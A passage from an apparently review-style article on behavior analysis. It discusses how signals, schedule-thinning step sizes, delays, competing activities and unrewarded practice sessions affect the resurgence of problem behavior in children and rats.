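The procedure may even have rewarded the old behavior by accident. If a rat pressed the second lever in the last three seconds of a no-reward period, the computer postponed the reward signal so that its arrival would not reward the press. Presses on the old lever caused no such delay, so the signal could come on just after one. A therapist who turns the card to green just after a child has hit someone would similarly risk rewarding the hitting.

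Browning and Shahan describe two experiments in which other signals reduced resurgence in rats. In the first, from 2017, Craig and colleagues stopped delivering food but kept lighting the food tray after some of the rats' responses. In the second, from 2019, Trask played a tone that the rats had heard while the replacement earned food and the old response earned nothing. Both signals had accompanied reward for the replacement, whereas a red card is shown when the replacement earns no reward. The signals may have worked by making the loss of food less noticeable, so these experiments are only indirect evidence that a red card helps.

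### Does the red card only postpone the problem?

A red card might weaken the tendency to hit, or it might only suppress hitting while the card is in view. The difference matters to families because cards get lost, and a grandparent may not know what they are for.

The choice model gives some reason to suspect that the effect is temporary. Its equations have no term for whether a signal announced the absence of reward, so five sessions without reward under a red card would lower the value of the request as much as five without reward or a card. By the time someone removed the card, the old behavior would have strengthened just as much relative to the request. The revised model's term for learning from the absence of reward would reduce this shift, but that term is the same with or without a card.

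The clinical studies don't show whether the signal only postpones problem behavior, because neither removed the red card after a long test to see whether the behavior then appeared. The rats that saw only the no-reward signal pressed the old lever less and less over five test sessions, as the other groups did, with no late surge. However, the signal hadn't reduced their pressing to begin with, so there was little pressing for it to postpone.

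The evidence is somewhat clearer about what happens without any cards. In the 2020 study, problem behavior resurged more in the setting where the signals were missing, even though the children had learned them thoroughly. The rats tested without a signal pressed the old lever at a higher rate than any other group, but the difference was not reliable.

This suggests that a parent who knows the tablet is about to become unavailable, for instance because of a long drive, should show the red card before the child asks. It is less certain that turning the card over would help after a request under the green card has already failed, because the children in both clinical studies saw the red card from the start of the test. If parents often turn it over late, the green card also becomes a less dependable sign that asking will work.

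### New rooms and new adults

A signal that works only with the therapist who taught it is of little use at home. The 2020 study is encouraging because the no-reward signal reduced resurgence in a different setting from the one where the children had learned the signals. Browning summarizes two other studies of transfer. In 2015, Fisher and colleagues found that children who had learned when to make requests did so correctly with new therapists and in new settings. Problem behavior also stayed low in the new settings when the familiar signals were present. In 2019, Greer and colleagues found that both benefits carried over from therapists to caregivers.

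These transfer studies concern treatment while it is still working, but going home often brings a drop in reward as well as a new setting. *The effects of discriminative stimuli on combined relapse* (2026) tested a signal under these conditions with 11 adults in a laboratory. Each adult went through four versions of the three-phase procedure. In the last phase, depending on the version, the newer response stopped earning reward, the setting changed, both changes occurred, or both occurred with a signal that had been present while the old response was on extinction.

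For five of the adults, the combined change brought back more of the old response than the sum of the separate effects, and for four it brought back about as much. The signal significantly reduced this combined effect for most of them. This result is promising for moving treatment from clinic to home, but the adults were typically developing and had no long history of severe problem behavior. Their signal had also been present during extinction of the old response while the newer one still earned reward, so it was more like a clinic's green card than its red one. If a parent can no longer provide the tablet but leaves the green card out, the child will soon learn that the card no longer signals that reward is available.

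## Should reward be reduced in small steps or large ones?

A red card signals to a child that requests won't work for now, but the therapist must decide how long the card stays red and how fast to lengthen that time. Suppose a family needs to be able to say no for eight minutes out of every ten. The therapist could add half a minute at a time, or go straight to eight minutes in the next session. Small steps seem safer, and in rats, the old behavior resurges much less after a small cut in reward than after a large one. Clinical results are less consistent, partly because a child whose reward is reduced in small steps goes through many more of them.

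### Three ways to reach the final schedule

In the traditional method, dense-to-lean thinning, the card first turns red for perhaps 15 or 30 seconds. Once problem behavior has stayed at least 80% below baseline for two or three sessions, the therapist adds another 15 to 30 seconds, repeating this until the child reaches the final schedule. The step size is a convention and does not depend on how the child is coping. Hanley and colleagues introduced this way of thinning a multiple schedule in 2001, and their results already gave some reason to doubt it. According to Strohmeier and colleagues, problem behavior stayed low through most of the small steps, then rose and varied a good deal at the final schedule before falling again.

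A therapist can also skip the steps and go straight to the final schedule. Hagopian and colleagues compared this with gradual thinning in 2004. The sudden move reached the final schedule sooner, and it seemed to produce less problem behavior in total over most of the thinning period. Betz and colleagues, whose study of signals included a sudden move, also had good results, but this was an easy test because two of their four participants showed no problem behavior before or after the switch, and the other two showed almost none.

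The terminal probe is a compromise, in which the therapist tries the final schedule once and uses the child's reaction to choose the next step. Strohmeier and colleagues describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. The parents say how long they need to be able to refuse a request. If they have no figure in mind, the therapist suggests 8 minutes of a 10-minute session. Parents who need 30 minutes in every hour start with the same share, 5 minutes of 10, and the therapist lengthens the whole session later.
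2. The child learns to make requests with the card always green. After two sessions with problem behavior at least 80% below baseline, the therapist usually adds a short red period, most often 30 seconds.
3. If that goes well, the therapist runs the probe, with one minute of green, eight of red and one more of green.
4. The therapist times how long after the card turns red problem behavior passes 20% of its baseline rate. For a child who used to hit five times a minute, that line is one hit a minute.
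5. In the next session, the card stays red for that length of time, rounded down to the minute. A child who crossed the line after 1 minute 40 seconds gets a red period of one minute.
6. After two good sessions, the therapist probes the full eight minutes again. Some therapists first double the red period, here to two minutes and then four, and probe again when it reaches half the final length. If problem behavior climbs back over the line for three sessions or more, the therapist returns to the previous step.

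Another version of the probe stops the clock at the first instance of problem behavior. One slap after 20 seconds would limit the next step to less than 20 seconds, even if the child sat calmly for the remaining seven and a half minutes. With the 20% line, the therapist can disregard that slap, but the child may hit several times before the therapist shortens the wait.

### The case for small steps

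The clearest evidence on step size comes from rats. In *Resurgence and downshifts in alternative reinforcement rate*, Shahan, Browning and colleagues (2020) first rewarded rats for pressing one lever. They then stopped rewarding those presses and made food available about every 10 seconds for pressing a second lever. Next, they cut the rate of food by a different amount for each group of rats.

| Average time between food deliveries after the cut | Available per hour | Size of the cut |
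|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | None |
| 20 seconds | 180 | 50% |
| 40 seconds | 90 | 75% |
| 80 seconds | 45 | 87.5% |
| No food | 0 | 100% |

Pressing on the old lever increased exponentially with the size of the cut. Each further cut of the same size multiplies the old behavior by the same factor, so the last part of a large cut causes most of the increase. The choice model predicts that larger cuts bring back more of the old behavior, and its revised version described the rats' response rates well. Ritchey also found that larger cuts brought back more of the old behavior in people who pressed buttons for points.

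Shahan and Greer (2021), in *Destructive behavior increases as a function of reductions in alternative reinforcement*, looked for this pattern in clinical data. They reanalyzed two studies of how common resurgence is during thinning, comparing the size of each cut in the availability of reward with the increase in problem behavior that followed. Larger cuts led to significantly larger increases. According to Strohmeier and colleagues, the analysis covered only ten treatments, but Falligant, Hagopian and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying increases in problem behavior following downshifts in reinforcement*, repeated it with two new sets of clinical records and got very similar results.

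The exponential relation in these records holds for the steps at which resurgence occurred, so it shows how bad resurgence will be if it happens. A therapist planning a whole treatment also needs to know how likely resurgence is at a small step or a large one, which the relation doesn't show.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

Suppose reward has to fall from 90% of the session to 10%, and a single step would add 30 hits to the next session. The therapist could instead take eight steps of 10 percentage points, waiting after each until the hitting has settled. Whether this reduces the total number of extra hits depends on how the number added by each step grows with the size of the step.

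| Extra hitting at each step | One large step | Eight small steps, added together |
|---|---|---|
| Grows exponentially with step size | 30 hits | 5 hits |
| Grows in proportion to step size | 30 hits | 30 hits |
| Is the same at every step | 30 hits | 240 hits |

The numbers are only illustrative. In the exponential case, the child hits about once in the session before each step, and each 10 points of the cut multiplies the number of hits by about 1.5.

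If Shahan and Greer's curve is right and applies to every step, small steps are much better. If the extra hitting only grows in proportion to the size of the step, small steps don't reduce the total, though they do keep any single session milder. If children react to any worsening of the schedule, regardless of its size, gradual thinning leads to more hitting because it worsens the schedule more often.

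### A test planned in advance

It is hard to tell from old records which of these is closest to the truth, because therapists choose the next step after seeing how the child is doing. A therapist who sees a child struggling may take smaller steps, which makes smaller steps look worse than they are. Greer, Shahan and colleagues (2024), in *Resurgence of Destructive Behavior Following Decreases in Alternative Reinforcement*, avoided this problem by setting the steps in advance. Theirs was the first such test of step size with people in treatment for destructive behavior.

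In the first experiment, five participants went through the same thinning steps in the same order. Resurgence was infrequent across steps and participants, and when it occurred, it was often too small to matter much clinically. This result is much better than expected from the records that Briggs and colleagues examined, in which problem behavior resurged at 47 of 111 steps, usually by a lot.

Greer and colleagues then put five new participants through the same steps in varied order, with the large cuts early for some and late for others. Resurgence was now most frequent, and generally largest, when the larger cuts came early.

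Since the steps were the same, their order must matter as well as their size. Under the choice model, there are two possible reasons. By the time a late cut is made, the request has been rewarded for longer, and the child has had practice at going without reward. The practice is probably more important, because longer treatment alone has done little to reduce resurgence in children, but this experiment did not separate the two.

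The result seems to conflict with Mitteer and colleagues' 2022 finding that problem behavior was no less likely to return at later changes than at earlier ones. But in ordinary thinning, every step leaves the child with less reward than the one before. If practice makes a given cut easier to tolerate but leaner schedules make relapse more likely, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

Greer and colleagues don't recommend that clinicians take a large step after a few successful small ones, although their results make that plan attractive. They say it needs more research, which seems right because their experiment included only five people.

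### The case against small steps

Strohmeier and colleagues reviewed records of autistic patients who had left an outpatient clinic between 2012 and 2023. They counted each treatment for one source of reward as one application. Therapists had used terminal probes in 25 applications, with 24 patients, and small steps alone in 13 applications, with nine patients.

Step size was measured as the drop in the share of the session in which requests worked. Lengthening the red period, when requests didn't work, from 30 seconds to 8 minutes in a 10-minute session lowers that share from 95% to 20%, a step of 0.75.

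| | Terminal probe | Small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 25 | 13 |
| Range of step sizes | 0 to 0.89 | 0 to 0.29 |
| Resurgence at least once | 15 (60%) | 9 (69%) |
| Final red period of 8 minutes or more | 16 (64%) | 0 |
| Final red period under 5 minutes | 3 (12%) | 9 (69%) |
| Average sessions to reach the final red period | 21 | 25 |
| Problem behavior at least 80% below baseline at the end | 20 (80%) | 12 (92%) |

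The probe group reached much longer periods without reward in slightly fewer sessions, and resurgence was, if anything, less common. More of the small-step applications ended with an 80% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small (p = 0.32).

Neither group showed the exponential relation. Larger steps were not reliably followed by larger increases in problem behavior, and step size accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in those increases. In the probe group, resurgence was about as likely after a small step as after a large one. Falligant and Kurtz, who helped confirm the exponential relation in 2022, were also on this team, so a prior preference for large steps is unlikely to explain the result.

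For steps up to 0.29, which both groups experienced, resurgence was more frequent in the small-step group. At the smallest steps, below 0.10, problem behavior resurged every time in the small-step group and a third of the time in the probe group. The small-step group also had more resurgence per treatment application, with about 2.3 instances (30 across 13 applications) compared with about 1.4 in the probe group (36 across 25). In both groups, roughly 70% of these increases took problem behavior above 20% of baseline, so most were large enough to concern a clinician.

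In 15 of the 25 applications, problem behavior never crossed the 20% line during the probe, so the therapist could use the full red period straight away. These patients probably did not need a long series of half-minute steps.

The probe seems to be a reasonable way to choose the next step but a poor way to predict the outcome of treatment. Of the 15 applications in which the patient got through the whole probe, 12 ended with problem behavior at least 80% below baseline. So did 8 of the other 10, the same rate. One patient got through a 15-minute probe but finished treatment at 8 minutes. Another lasted about a minute of an 8-minute probe, yet later reached the full 8 minutes with problem behavior 97% below baseline.

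Strohmeier and colleagues suggest that the probe, besides saving time, may make later steps easier, because a child who sits through one long red period may learn what the red card means better than a child who has seen it for only 15 seconds at a time. The lower rate of resurgence at small steps in the probe group is consistent with this idea, but also with several more mundane explanations.

### What could reconcile the results?

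The two groups at the clinic had different goals. The probe procedure requires a target, and every patient in that group had one of at least three minutes without reward, usually eight. In the small-step group, one three-year-old finished with red periods of 10 and 30 seconds, although her problem behavior was 98% and 100% below baseline and had never resurged. Nothing in her behavior suggests that she had reached her limit. Her parents may have wanted no more, or the family may have run out of time at the clinic. The short final periods therefore don't show that small steps fail to produce long periods without reward. They do make the 92% success rate less impressive, since it is easier to keep a child calm for 10 seconds than for eight minutes.

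Nobody assigned patients to the methods at random, either. If therapists tended to use tiny steps with the children who reacted worst to waiting, resurgence would be common with tiny steps even if they helped prevent it. This could explain the strange result that resurgence always followed the smallest steps in the small-step group. Strohmeier and colleagues don't report how therapists chose the method, so the size of any such bias is unknown. One child also supplied four of the 13 small-step applications, which could have changed the percentages considerably.

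The study also excluded children who got extra help during thinning, such as toys to play with during the red period. This was one of the criteria, and only 24 of the 201 patients with whom the clinic had used terminal probes met them all. A child who reacted violently to a probe, or to small steps, and then got extra help would not be in the data. The figures therefore describe children who could manage with thinning alone, and may understate the trouble that either method causes.

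No step in the small-step group was larger than 0.29. Even if resurgence grows exponentially, the curve is fairly flat over such a narrow range, and ordinary variation between children could hide the slope. This can't explain the result for the probe group, whose steps covered almost the whole range. But many of those patients had already been through a probe when they took their later steps, so step size and the patient's experience of waiting changed together.

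The researchers' rule for counting resurgence could also obscure its relation to step size. They recorded resurgence when either of the two sessions after a step had a higher rate than all three sessions before it. Like the rule that Briggs and colleagues used, this one counts some chance increases, at up to two steps in five, whatever the step size. A treatment with more steps is also more likely to include at least one chance increase, which inflates the share of small-step applications with at least one resurgence.

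A 2024 study by Strohmeier's team found a wider gap, with resurgence in 13 of 24 probe applications (54%) and 16 of 18 small-step ones (89%). The increases were slightly larger on average with probes, but the difference was not reliable. Eight of the nine small-step patients in the 2025 study came from the 2024 one, so the two studies are not independent evidence in favor of probes.

Some of the disagreement may disappear once we separate the effect of a single step from that of a whole treatment. Shahan and Greer asked how much problem behavior increases after a cut of a given size, and larger increases do seem to follow larger cuts. Strohmeier and colleagues also compared entire treatments, where a child who takes ten small steps has ten occasions for resurgence instead of the two that come with two large steps. Small steps could therefore produce milder episodes but more of them. The finding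 that large cuts are worst early in treatment doesn't rule out a probe, which is a large early cut that lasts only one session before the therapist returns to a wait the child has already managed.

For a child who hits their own head or gouges their eyes, the worst session matters more than the number of sessions, so a therapist has good reason to start with small steps and probe later, if at all. An early probe risks little with a child who rips paper or screams, and it may save weeks. The data so far can't show how much the choice between small and large steps matters. Strohmeier and colleagues call for a randomized comparison with the same final schedule for both groups, which could show this.

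### Does thinning prevent resurgence or bring it forward?

All of these studies concern problem behavior during thinning. Clinicians also hope that once a child has adjusted to less reward, problem behavior will resurge less if the reward later stops altogether. Experiments with rats support this hope, but the rats that benefited did worse earlier in treatment.

Winterbauer and Bouton (2012) gradually reduced the food that rats earned for a replacement response to about once every two minutes. When the food ended, these rats showed less resurgence than rats kept on a rich schedule. But the first group had already begun pressing the old lever more while the food was becoming scarcer, which the researchers called "early resurgence".

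In 2013, Sweeney and Shahan tried to combine the quick suppression that frequent reward produces with the smaller resurgence that follows infrequent reward. In *Effects of high, low, and thinning rates of alternative reinforcement*, they compared a high rate of food for the replacement response (about every 10 seconds), a low rate (about every 100 seconds), and a rate that started high and gradually fell.

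The high rate of replacement reward suppressed the old response best during treatment, but the old response resurged when the food stopped. The low and falling rates suppressed the old response less well, but it did not increase when the food stopped. Starting with a high rate and thinning it therefore did not achieve both strong suppression during treatment and no resurgence afterward. The low rate may have suppressed the old response no better than extinction without replacement reward.

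Behavior that increases less at the end of treatment can still occur more often overall. Imagine one rat that presses the old lever once a minute during ten treatment sessions and five times a minute in a single test session, and another that presses three times a minute in all eleven sessions. Only the first rat resurges, but if each session lasts 30 minutes, it makes 450 presses in total and the second makes 990. Shahan and colleagues (2025) suggest that the total number of occurrences over a treatment may matter more in a clinic than the rate in any session.

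The trade-off is probably less severe for children than for these rats. In rat experiments, food usually becomes scarcer on a set timetable, however the rat is responding. A therapist waits until problem behavior is low before taking the next step, returns to an earlier one if it rises, and uses colored cards as signals. Most of the children in both of Strohmeier's groups reached the end of thinning with problem behavior well under control.

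Making resurgence happen earlier can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the total, because more of the hitting then happens at the clinic, where it is less likely than at home to injure anyone or be rewarded with the tablet.

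## What other procedures make a wait for reward tolerable?

Colored cards let a child tell when asking will work, and a therapist controls how fast the waits grow by choosing the step size. The therapist can also change what starts a wait, what ends it, and what the child can do in the meantime.

A systematic review of research from 1985 to 2022 found 82 articles on thinning after functional communication training, with 296 participants and 401 applications. Of the nine procedures the reviewers counted, the four most common were multiple schedules, chained schedules (the child does some work before a request can succeed), delays between the request and the reward, and response restriction (the therapist takes the request card away for a while).

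The reviewers found ample evidence that thinning works, but could not say which procedure works best. Studies that used the same procedure often carried it out very differently. Researchers also tended to choose a procedure based on which reward the problem behavior had produced, so a difference in results between two procedures could be due to differences between the children. Muharib, Alrasheed and colleagues (2019), in *Thinning Schedules of Reinforcement Following Functional Communication Training for Children*, pooled 28 studies and found moderate effects, but an overall average is little help to a therapist deciding between a delay and a chained schedule. That decision requires studies that compared procedures directly, and these are few and small.

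### Why a growing delay weakens the request

In the simplest procedure, the therapist delays the reward after each request and lengthens the delay over many sessions. In Hanley and colleagues' comparison, this led the participant to stop asking.

Suppose a child hands over a card to request a tablet, and repeats the request every ten seconds until the tablet arrives. With a five-second delay, every request still gets the tablet. With a one-minute delay, the child makes six requests for each tablet, and with a five-minute delay, 30 requests. The child may not realize that the delay is timed from the first request. The tablet most immediately rewards whatever the child did just before it arrived, which could include slapping someone.

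The matching law gives a rough estimate of how much the value of asking falls as the delay grows. Value depends on the rate of reward times its immediacy, which is most simply measured as one divided by the delay. If the child keeps the tablet for 20 seconds each time and asks again as soon as it is gone, lengthening the delay from ten seconds to one minute cuts the rewards from 120 an hour to 45. The rate falls to 37.5% of its earlier level and immediacy falls to a sixth, so the value of asking falls to about 6%. A multiple schedule that cut the rate by the same amount, but still rewarded each successful request at once, would leave 37.5% of the value. The formula probably exaggerates the effect of short delays, but a longer delay does make the reward both rarer and later.

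Delays sometimes work. Miller (2019), in *Evaluating the Use of Competing Items in a Multiple Schedule*, describes a series of 21 inpatient cases that Hagopian and colleagues published in 1998. Functional communication training with extinction met the researchers' standard, a 90% reduction in problem behavior, in 11 of 25 applications (44%). Where therapists lengthened the delay and kept that reduction, the delay averaged six minutes, which would be long enough for a parent to change a diaper or take a phone call. Many later studies require only an 80% reduction, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the 44%. Some programs have added punishment, and every application in the 1998 series that combined it with functional communication training succeeded.

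### Ending the wait with time or with behavior

In a time-based delay, the therapist returns the tablet after a set time, such as two minutes, whatever the child has been doing. In a contingency-based delay, the therapist returns it once the child has done something acceptable, such as putting away ten blocks. The therapist lengthens a time-based delay by adding time and a contingency-based delay by asking the child to do more.

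Ghaemmaghami, Hanley and Jessel (2016), in *Contingencies Promote Delay Tolerance*, were the first to compare the two directly. The four participants' problem behavior included aggression, self-injury, and vocal and motor disruption. Each person served as their own comparison in single-subject designs. All four showed less problem behavior when the delay depended on what they did. They also kept making requests at suitable rates and complied with demands.

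The result held across different people, rewards and settings, which is encouraging with so few participants. But it doesn't explain why the contingency-based delay worked better. That kind of delay rewards an acceptable behavior, gives the child something to do, and may let the child shorten the wait by working faster. A child in a time-based delay has no way to bring the tablet back sooner, and has probably learned that hitting used to work.

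Drifke and colleagues (2020), in *DRA contingencies promote improved tolerance to delayed reinforcement during FCT*, compared ending a wait after a fixed time, after a period without problem behavior, and after the child made a particular acceptable response. The last worked best. The second method also made the reward depend on the child's behavior, so that alone doesn't seem to be enough. Children apparently do better when they can do something specific to end the wait. It is also easier for a child to notice that tidying up brought the tablet back than to notice that not hitting did.

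Contingency-based delays are widely used. Muharib, Dowdy and colleagues (2022) found 33 experimental studies for their meta-analysis, *Contingency-Based Delay to Reinforcement Following Functional Communication Training for Autistic Individuals*. The two comparisons are more relevant to a therapist's choice, however, because they tested different ways of ending the wait against each other.

A related procedure teaches the child how to respond to a refusal. *The Performance-based IISCA Can Inform Effective and Socially Meaningful Skill-based Treatment* describes a version that begins after the child has learned to make requests with little or no problem behavior. The clinician grants about half of the child's requests straight away and refuses the rest, apologizing and explaining that a little work has to come first. After a refusal, the child gets the reward only after making a "tolerance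 response" that the clinician has taught, which might be as simple as saying "okay". Because half of the requests still work at once, requesting is less likely to weaken than if every request were delayed.

All of these procedures assume that an adult can provide the reward when the child has earned it. If a parent promises the tablet for putting away ten blocks and then can't provide it because the battery is dead, the parent has put both the request and the tidying on extinction. During waits like this, the parent can still give the child something to do, but should probably not promise the tablet in return until it works.

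### Work before a break

Delays pose a different problem when the reward is a break from work. If a child hits to get out of schoolwork and a therapist simply makes the child wait two minutes for a break, the child may tolerate the delay but sit at the desk without doing any schoolwork.

Under a chained schedule, the child must complete each part of a sequence before the next becomes available, and each part has its own signal. DeBrine, Zangrillo and Walker (2026), in *Incorporating Naturally Occurring Discriminative Stimuli Within Multiple Schedule Arrangements*, describe a sequence in which the child completes one task before being able to ask for a break, and later several. For example, a therapist asks a child to write one word and puts a break card on the table when the word is finished. The child hands over the card and gets a break. Once problem behavior is low, the card appears after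 two words, then four. Clinicians call this gradual increase in work "demand fading." Rose's and Jasper's mothers used much the same arrangement at home when they raised the number of tasks from two to eight.

The card's appearance matters because it signals when asking will work. A tandem schedule has the same work requirement but no signal, so the child has to find out when asking will work. *Using Chained or Tandem Schedules With Functional Communication Training*, a review of 38 articles, found larger reductions in problem behavior with chained schedules. This agrees with the comparisons of multiple and mixed schedules, in which signals made thinning easier for children waiting for a reward.

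Chained and tandem schedules don't prevent resurgence, which the same review found in 77% of cases and at 31% of thinning steps. The share of cases is similar to what Briggs and colleagues found, but the share of steps is lower. The lower share of steps could mean that adding a task is easier on a child than adding a minute of waiting. It could equally come from smaller steps or a different rule for counting resurgence, so it is weak evidence for choosing one schedule over another.

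In published studies, thinning may also stop well short of what a family or school needs. In *Chaining Differential Reinforcement of Compliance and Functional Communication Training*, the researchers thinned the schedule until participants had to complete five tasks, which was enough to show that the method could work. They then set goals based on what each participant and their caregivers needed, and continued thinning for every participant. They did not try the five-task requirement at the outset to see whether gradual thinning was necessary, and they suggest that future researchers do so.

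In a multiple schedule, the green card comes back after four minutes whatever the child does, but in a chained schedule, the break card appears only if the child does the work. If the first task is too hard, the child never gets the chance to ask for a break, and hitting may be the only thing that has ever ended such work. The first task should therefore be one the child can do and usually does.

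### Taking the card away

In response restriction, the therapist removes the request card when the tablet is unavailable and returns it when requests will be rewarded again, so the child cannot make requests that go unrewarded. This may suit a child who has not yet learned what red and green mean. The missing card itself soon becomes a signal that the tablet is unavailable.

The method works only when the child asks with something the therapist can take away, such as a card, rather than with a spoken word or a sign. The child may also resist having the card taken away, and while it is gone, the child can still hit but has no acceptable way to ask for the tablet. If the child does not speak and uses the same set of cards to ask for water or the toilet, the therapist must remove only the card for the tablet.

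Response restriction, which means removing the request card during the wait, is among the four most common procedures. It is convenient because many therapists already teach requests with a card, which is easy to prompt. Its popularity isn't evidence that it works better than leaving the card in place and adding a red signal.

### Something else to do

In most thinning procedures, the child waits with little to do. This makes the wait harder than necessary, since a home usually has other toys. Economists call two goods substitutes if people buy less of one when the other is easier to get. Clinicians look for such a substitute for the tablet, or whatever else the problem behavior used to earn, and offer it during the wait. They call it a competing item or activity.

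A favorite toy does not necessarily compete with an adult's attention, so therapists test which toys do. Miller describes how Fisher and colleagues did this in 2004 with a participant whose destructive behavior earned attention. They introduced toys one after another in short sessions, looking for toys that the participant played with for most of the session and that kept destructive behavior low. The test was demanding because destructive behavior still earned attention throughout, so the participant could get attention at any time. Free access to the toys that passed reduced destructive behavior more efficiently than withholding attention alone.

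Hagopian, Kuhn and colleagues (2005), in *Schedule Thinning Following Communication Training*, used competing items during thinning. Under a multiple schedule, problem behavior in the periods without reward was lower when the items were available. When the multiple schedule alone had not lowered problem behavior enough, competing items reduced it to the treatment goal during delays.

The substitute can be something other than a toy, and the child need not especially like it. Fuhrman, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Competing Activities to Enhance Functional Communication Training during Reinforcement Schedule Thinning*, alternated activities for two boys during the periods when requests earned no reward. Alan, who was three and autistic, got an item he liked less than the one he was waiting for. For Jacob, who was six, the researchers tried a therapist's attention and a gradually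 increasing amount of work. At least one activity helped each boy, and both kept making requests. The researchers had to test more than one activity for Jacob, which suggests that a therapist shouldn't expect the first choice to work.

Children also seem to like having other items or activities during the wait. In *Efficiency and preference for alternative activities during schedule thinning*, four participants went through thinning with and without these alternatives. All four reached the final schedule when they had alternatives, and the condition they preferred was also the most efficient.

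Miller tested whether competing items could speed up thinning, because the usual small steps can take more than 100 sessions. All four children, who were autistic, reached the final waiting period with problem behavior at least 80% below baseline. However, two had already reached it without competing items, during an initial assessment to find a suitable starting interval. If Miller had skipped that assessment, the items would have seemed responsible for all four results. The other two children are better evidence that the items help, but two is a very small number.

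A child who has learned to wait eight minutes with a competing item, such as a puzzle, may not be able to wait that long without it, and the item may not always be available. Miller's procedure included a stage that gradually reduced access to these items. This stage may not be worth much extra time in the clinic if the child will usually have something to play with at home, but a family that spends hours in the car or in waiting rooms could need it.

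### How a clinician chooses

A 2011 practice guide covered the common schedules, ways of progressing to the final schedule, and extra components for keeping problem behavior low. Kranak and Brown (2024) revised this advice in *Updated Recommendations for Reinforcement Schedule Thinning following Functional Communication Training*. When a clinician applies such guidance to one child, the research supports some decisions much better than others.

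Clinicians usually choose the type of schedule first, mostly by custom. They tend to use chained schedules when problem behavior earned escape from work, and multiple schedules or response restriction when it earned attention or a tablet. The custom is sensible, because a teacher wants the work done and a parent on the phone mainly wants a few quiet minutes. But researchers have mostly followed it too, so there is little evidence on whether the alternatives would work as well.

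Clinicians have better grounds for adding signals, since direct comparisons favor them in both multiple and chained schedules. If a delay is unavoidable, comparisons also favor ending it when the child does something acceptable, and filling it with an activity the therapist has tested. Each comparison involved a handful of children, mostly in clinics with skilled therapists. These results are still the best reason to avoid simply lengthening the delay, which is probably what most parents would try first.

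In 2018, Call and colleagues proposed setting the first wait at twice the child's average time between requests, measured while every request is rewarded, rather than at the conventional 15 or 30 seconds. A child who asks every 25 seconds would first wait 50 seconds. They reasoned that the time between requests shows how long the child takes to want the reward again. Miller objects that the rule is not based on when problem behavior starts, and that some children who ask often may wait calmly while others who seldom ask do not. Miller's assessment, like a terminal probe, measures problem behavior at particular waiting times.

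The final wait should depend on what the family needs. But parents or teachers helped choose the final schedule or carry out the thinning in very few of the articles from 1985 to 2022, and few of the studies took place in homes or schools. A parent who needs half an hour to cook dinner can ask for a schedule that allows it, and a therapist can build up to it with work, signals and toys. The therapist will then have to test at home whether the child still waits that long when the parent runs the schedule alone and a younger sibling is in the room.

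## Can practice without reward reduce later resurgence?

A child who has learned to wait when a red card is showing may still face times when asking for the tablet doesn't work and there is no card to signal this. A therapist can prepare the child by running some sessions in which neither asking nor hitting is rewarded. This practice is based on a theory of why the loss of reward causes resurgence of the old behavior. Experiments with rats support the idea well, but there is much less evidence from children.

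### Reward as part of the setting

Context theory, developed by Mark Bouton and colleagues, treats resurgence as a form of renewal, the return of a behavior after a change of setting. Trask and colleagues describe several kinds of renewal in rats. A rat that learns to press a lever for food in one box, and stops in a second box where pressing earns nothing, will start again when it goes back to the first. Pressing also returns if the rat moves to a third box it has never been in, so leaving the box where it stopped pressing seems to be enough, even without the first box to remind it of food.

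According to context theory, the arrival of food can be part of the setting, just like the walls and floor. Bouton and colleagues tested this in 1993 by teaching rats that a tone meant food. One group received extra food between tones during this training. Another group received extra food only later, when the tone no longer led to food. In the final test, the first group responded more to the tone when extra food was arriving, and the second group responded less. The effects were opposite because the groups had learned different things about the tone while extra food was arriving.

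In functional communication training, the child stops hitting in sessions where the card still earns the tablet. When the card stops working, the room and the therapist are the same, but the child has never learned that hitting still earns nothing when the card doesn't work.

An older explanation, from Leitenberg and colleagues, is that the replacement behavior keeps an animal so busy that it never learns that the old response has stopped working. This might happen sometimes, but Trask and colleagues mention a group of rats that pressed the old lever an average of 597 times without reward in the first treatment session alone. Those rats had plenty of chances to learn this, and they still showed strong resurgence later.

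A weakness of context theory is that it doesn't specify how much the reward must change before an animal treats the situation as new. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has trouble explaining why rats on two fairly dense schedules showed similar resurgence, even though one schedule was leaner and so more like the test conditions.

### Putting the test into the treatment

If resurgence occurs because the absence of reward is unfamiliar, treatment should include some sessions without reward. Schepers and Bouton tested this with rats in 2015. The rats first learned to press a lever for food. In the seven treatment sessions that followed, pressing it produced no food, but a second lever was available. One group could earn food on the second lever about every 10 seconds in sessions 1, 3, 5 and 7, and none in sessions 2, 4 and 6. A second group could earn food about every 10 seconds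 in all seven sessions. A third could earn it about every 17.5 seconds in every session, which matched the first group's average across treatment.

When all food stopped, the two groups with constant reward went back to the old lever to about the same extent. The alternating group showed no resurgence. One constant group matched its average rate of reward and the other matched its rate in the last session, so neither rate can explain its advantage.

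Researchers now call this method contingency discrimination training. A contingency is the rule that links a response to its reward, and the child learns to tell which rule applies by whether asking works. In "on" sessions every request earns the tablet, and in "off" sessions no request does. Hitting earns nothing in either kind of session. The child can therefore learn that a failed request doesn't mean hitting will work.

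The failed request is the signal, so no colored card is needed. NIH's *Basic and Clinical Studies in Reinforcing Positive Behaviors* (2024), a summary of Shahan's research grant, presents this as an advantage over signals that caregivers may lose or use incorrectly. This approach also suits failures that a parent can't announce in advance, such as a dead battery.

Shahan and colleagues report that as few as three cycles of on and off sessions can substantially reduce resurgence, and that further cycles add relatively little. In the 2020 experiment that led to the revised choice model, alternating sessions led to less resurgence than constant treatment of any of the five lengths tested.

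An animal can also get this kind of practice by accident. In 2014, Bouton and Schepers required rats to go 45 seconds without pressing the old lever before they could earn food on the new one. These rats pressed the old lever a lot in the early sessions and so earned little food. They later showed less resurgence than rats without the requirement. A third group, which could earn food at the same moments without having to hold back, benefited just as much, which suggests that the benefit did not come from learning restraint. Food was equally scarce for both groups, and both had begun to give up the old lever under those conditions.

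### How long should the unrewarded sessions be?

Early experiments with rats used on and off sessions of equal length, so the replacement response went unrewarded for nearly as long as it was rewarded. Few clinicians would want to leave a child's requests unrewarded for that long. Shahan and colleagues tested whether shorter off sessions would work in an experiment published in December 2025.

Forty-nine rats learned to press a lever that produced food about every 10 seconds. After 25 sessions, the rats were pressing about 47 times a minute. In the next 13 sessions, pressing this lever produced no food. A second lever produced food about every 10 seconds in the on sessions, which always lasted 30 minutes. One group had only on sessions. The other four had seven on sessions with six off sessions between them. All five groups then had seven 30-minute test sessions without food.

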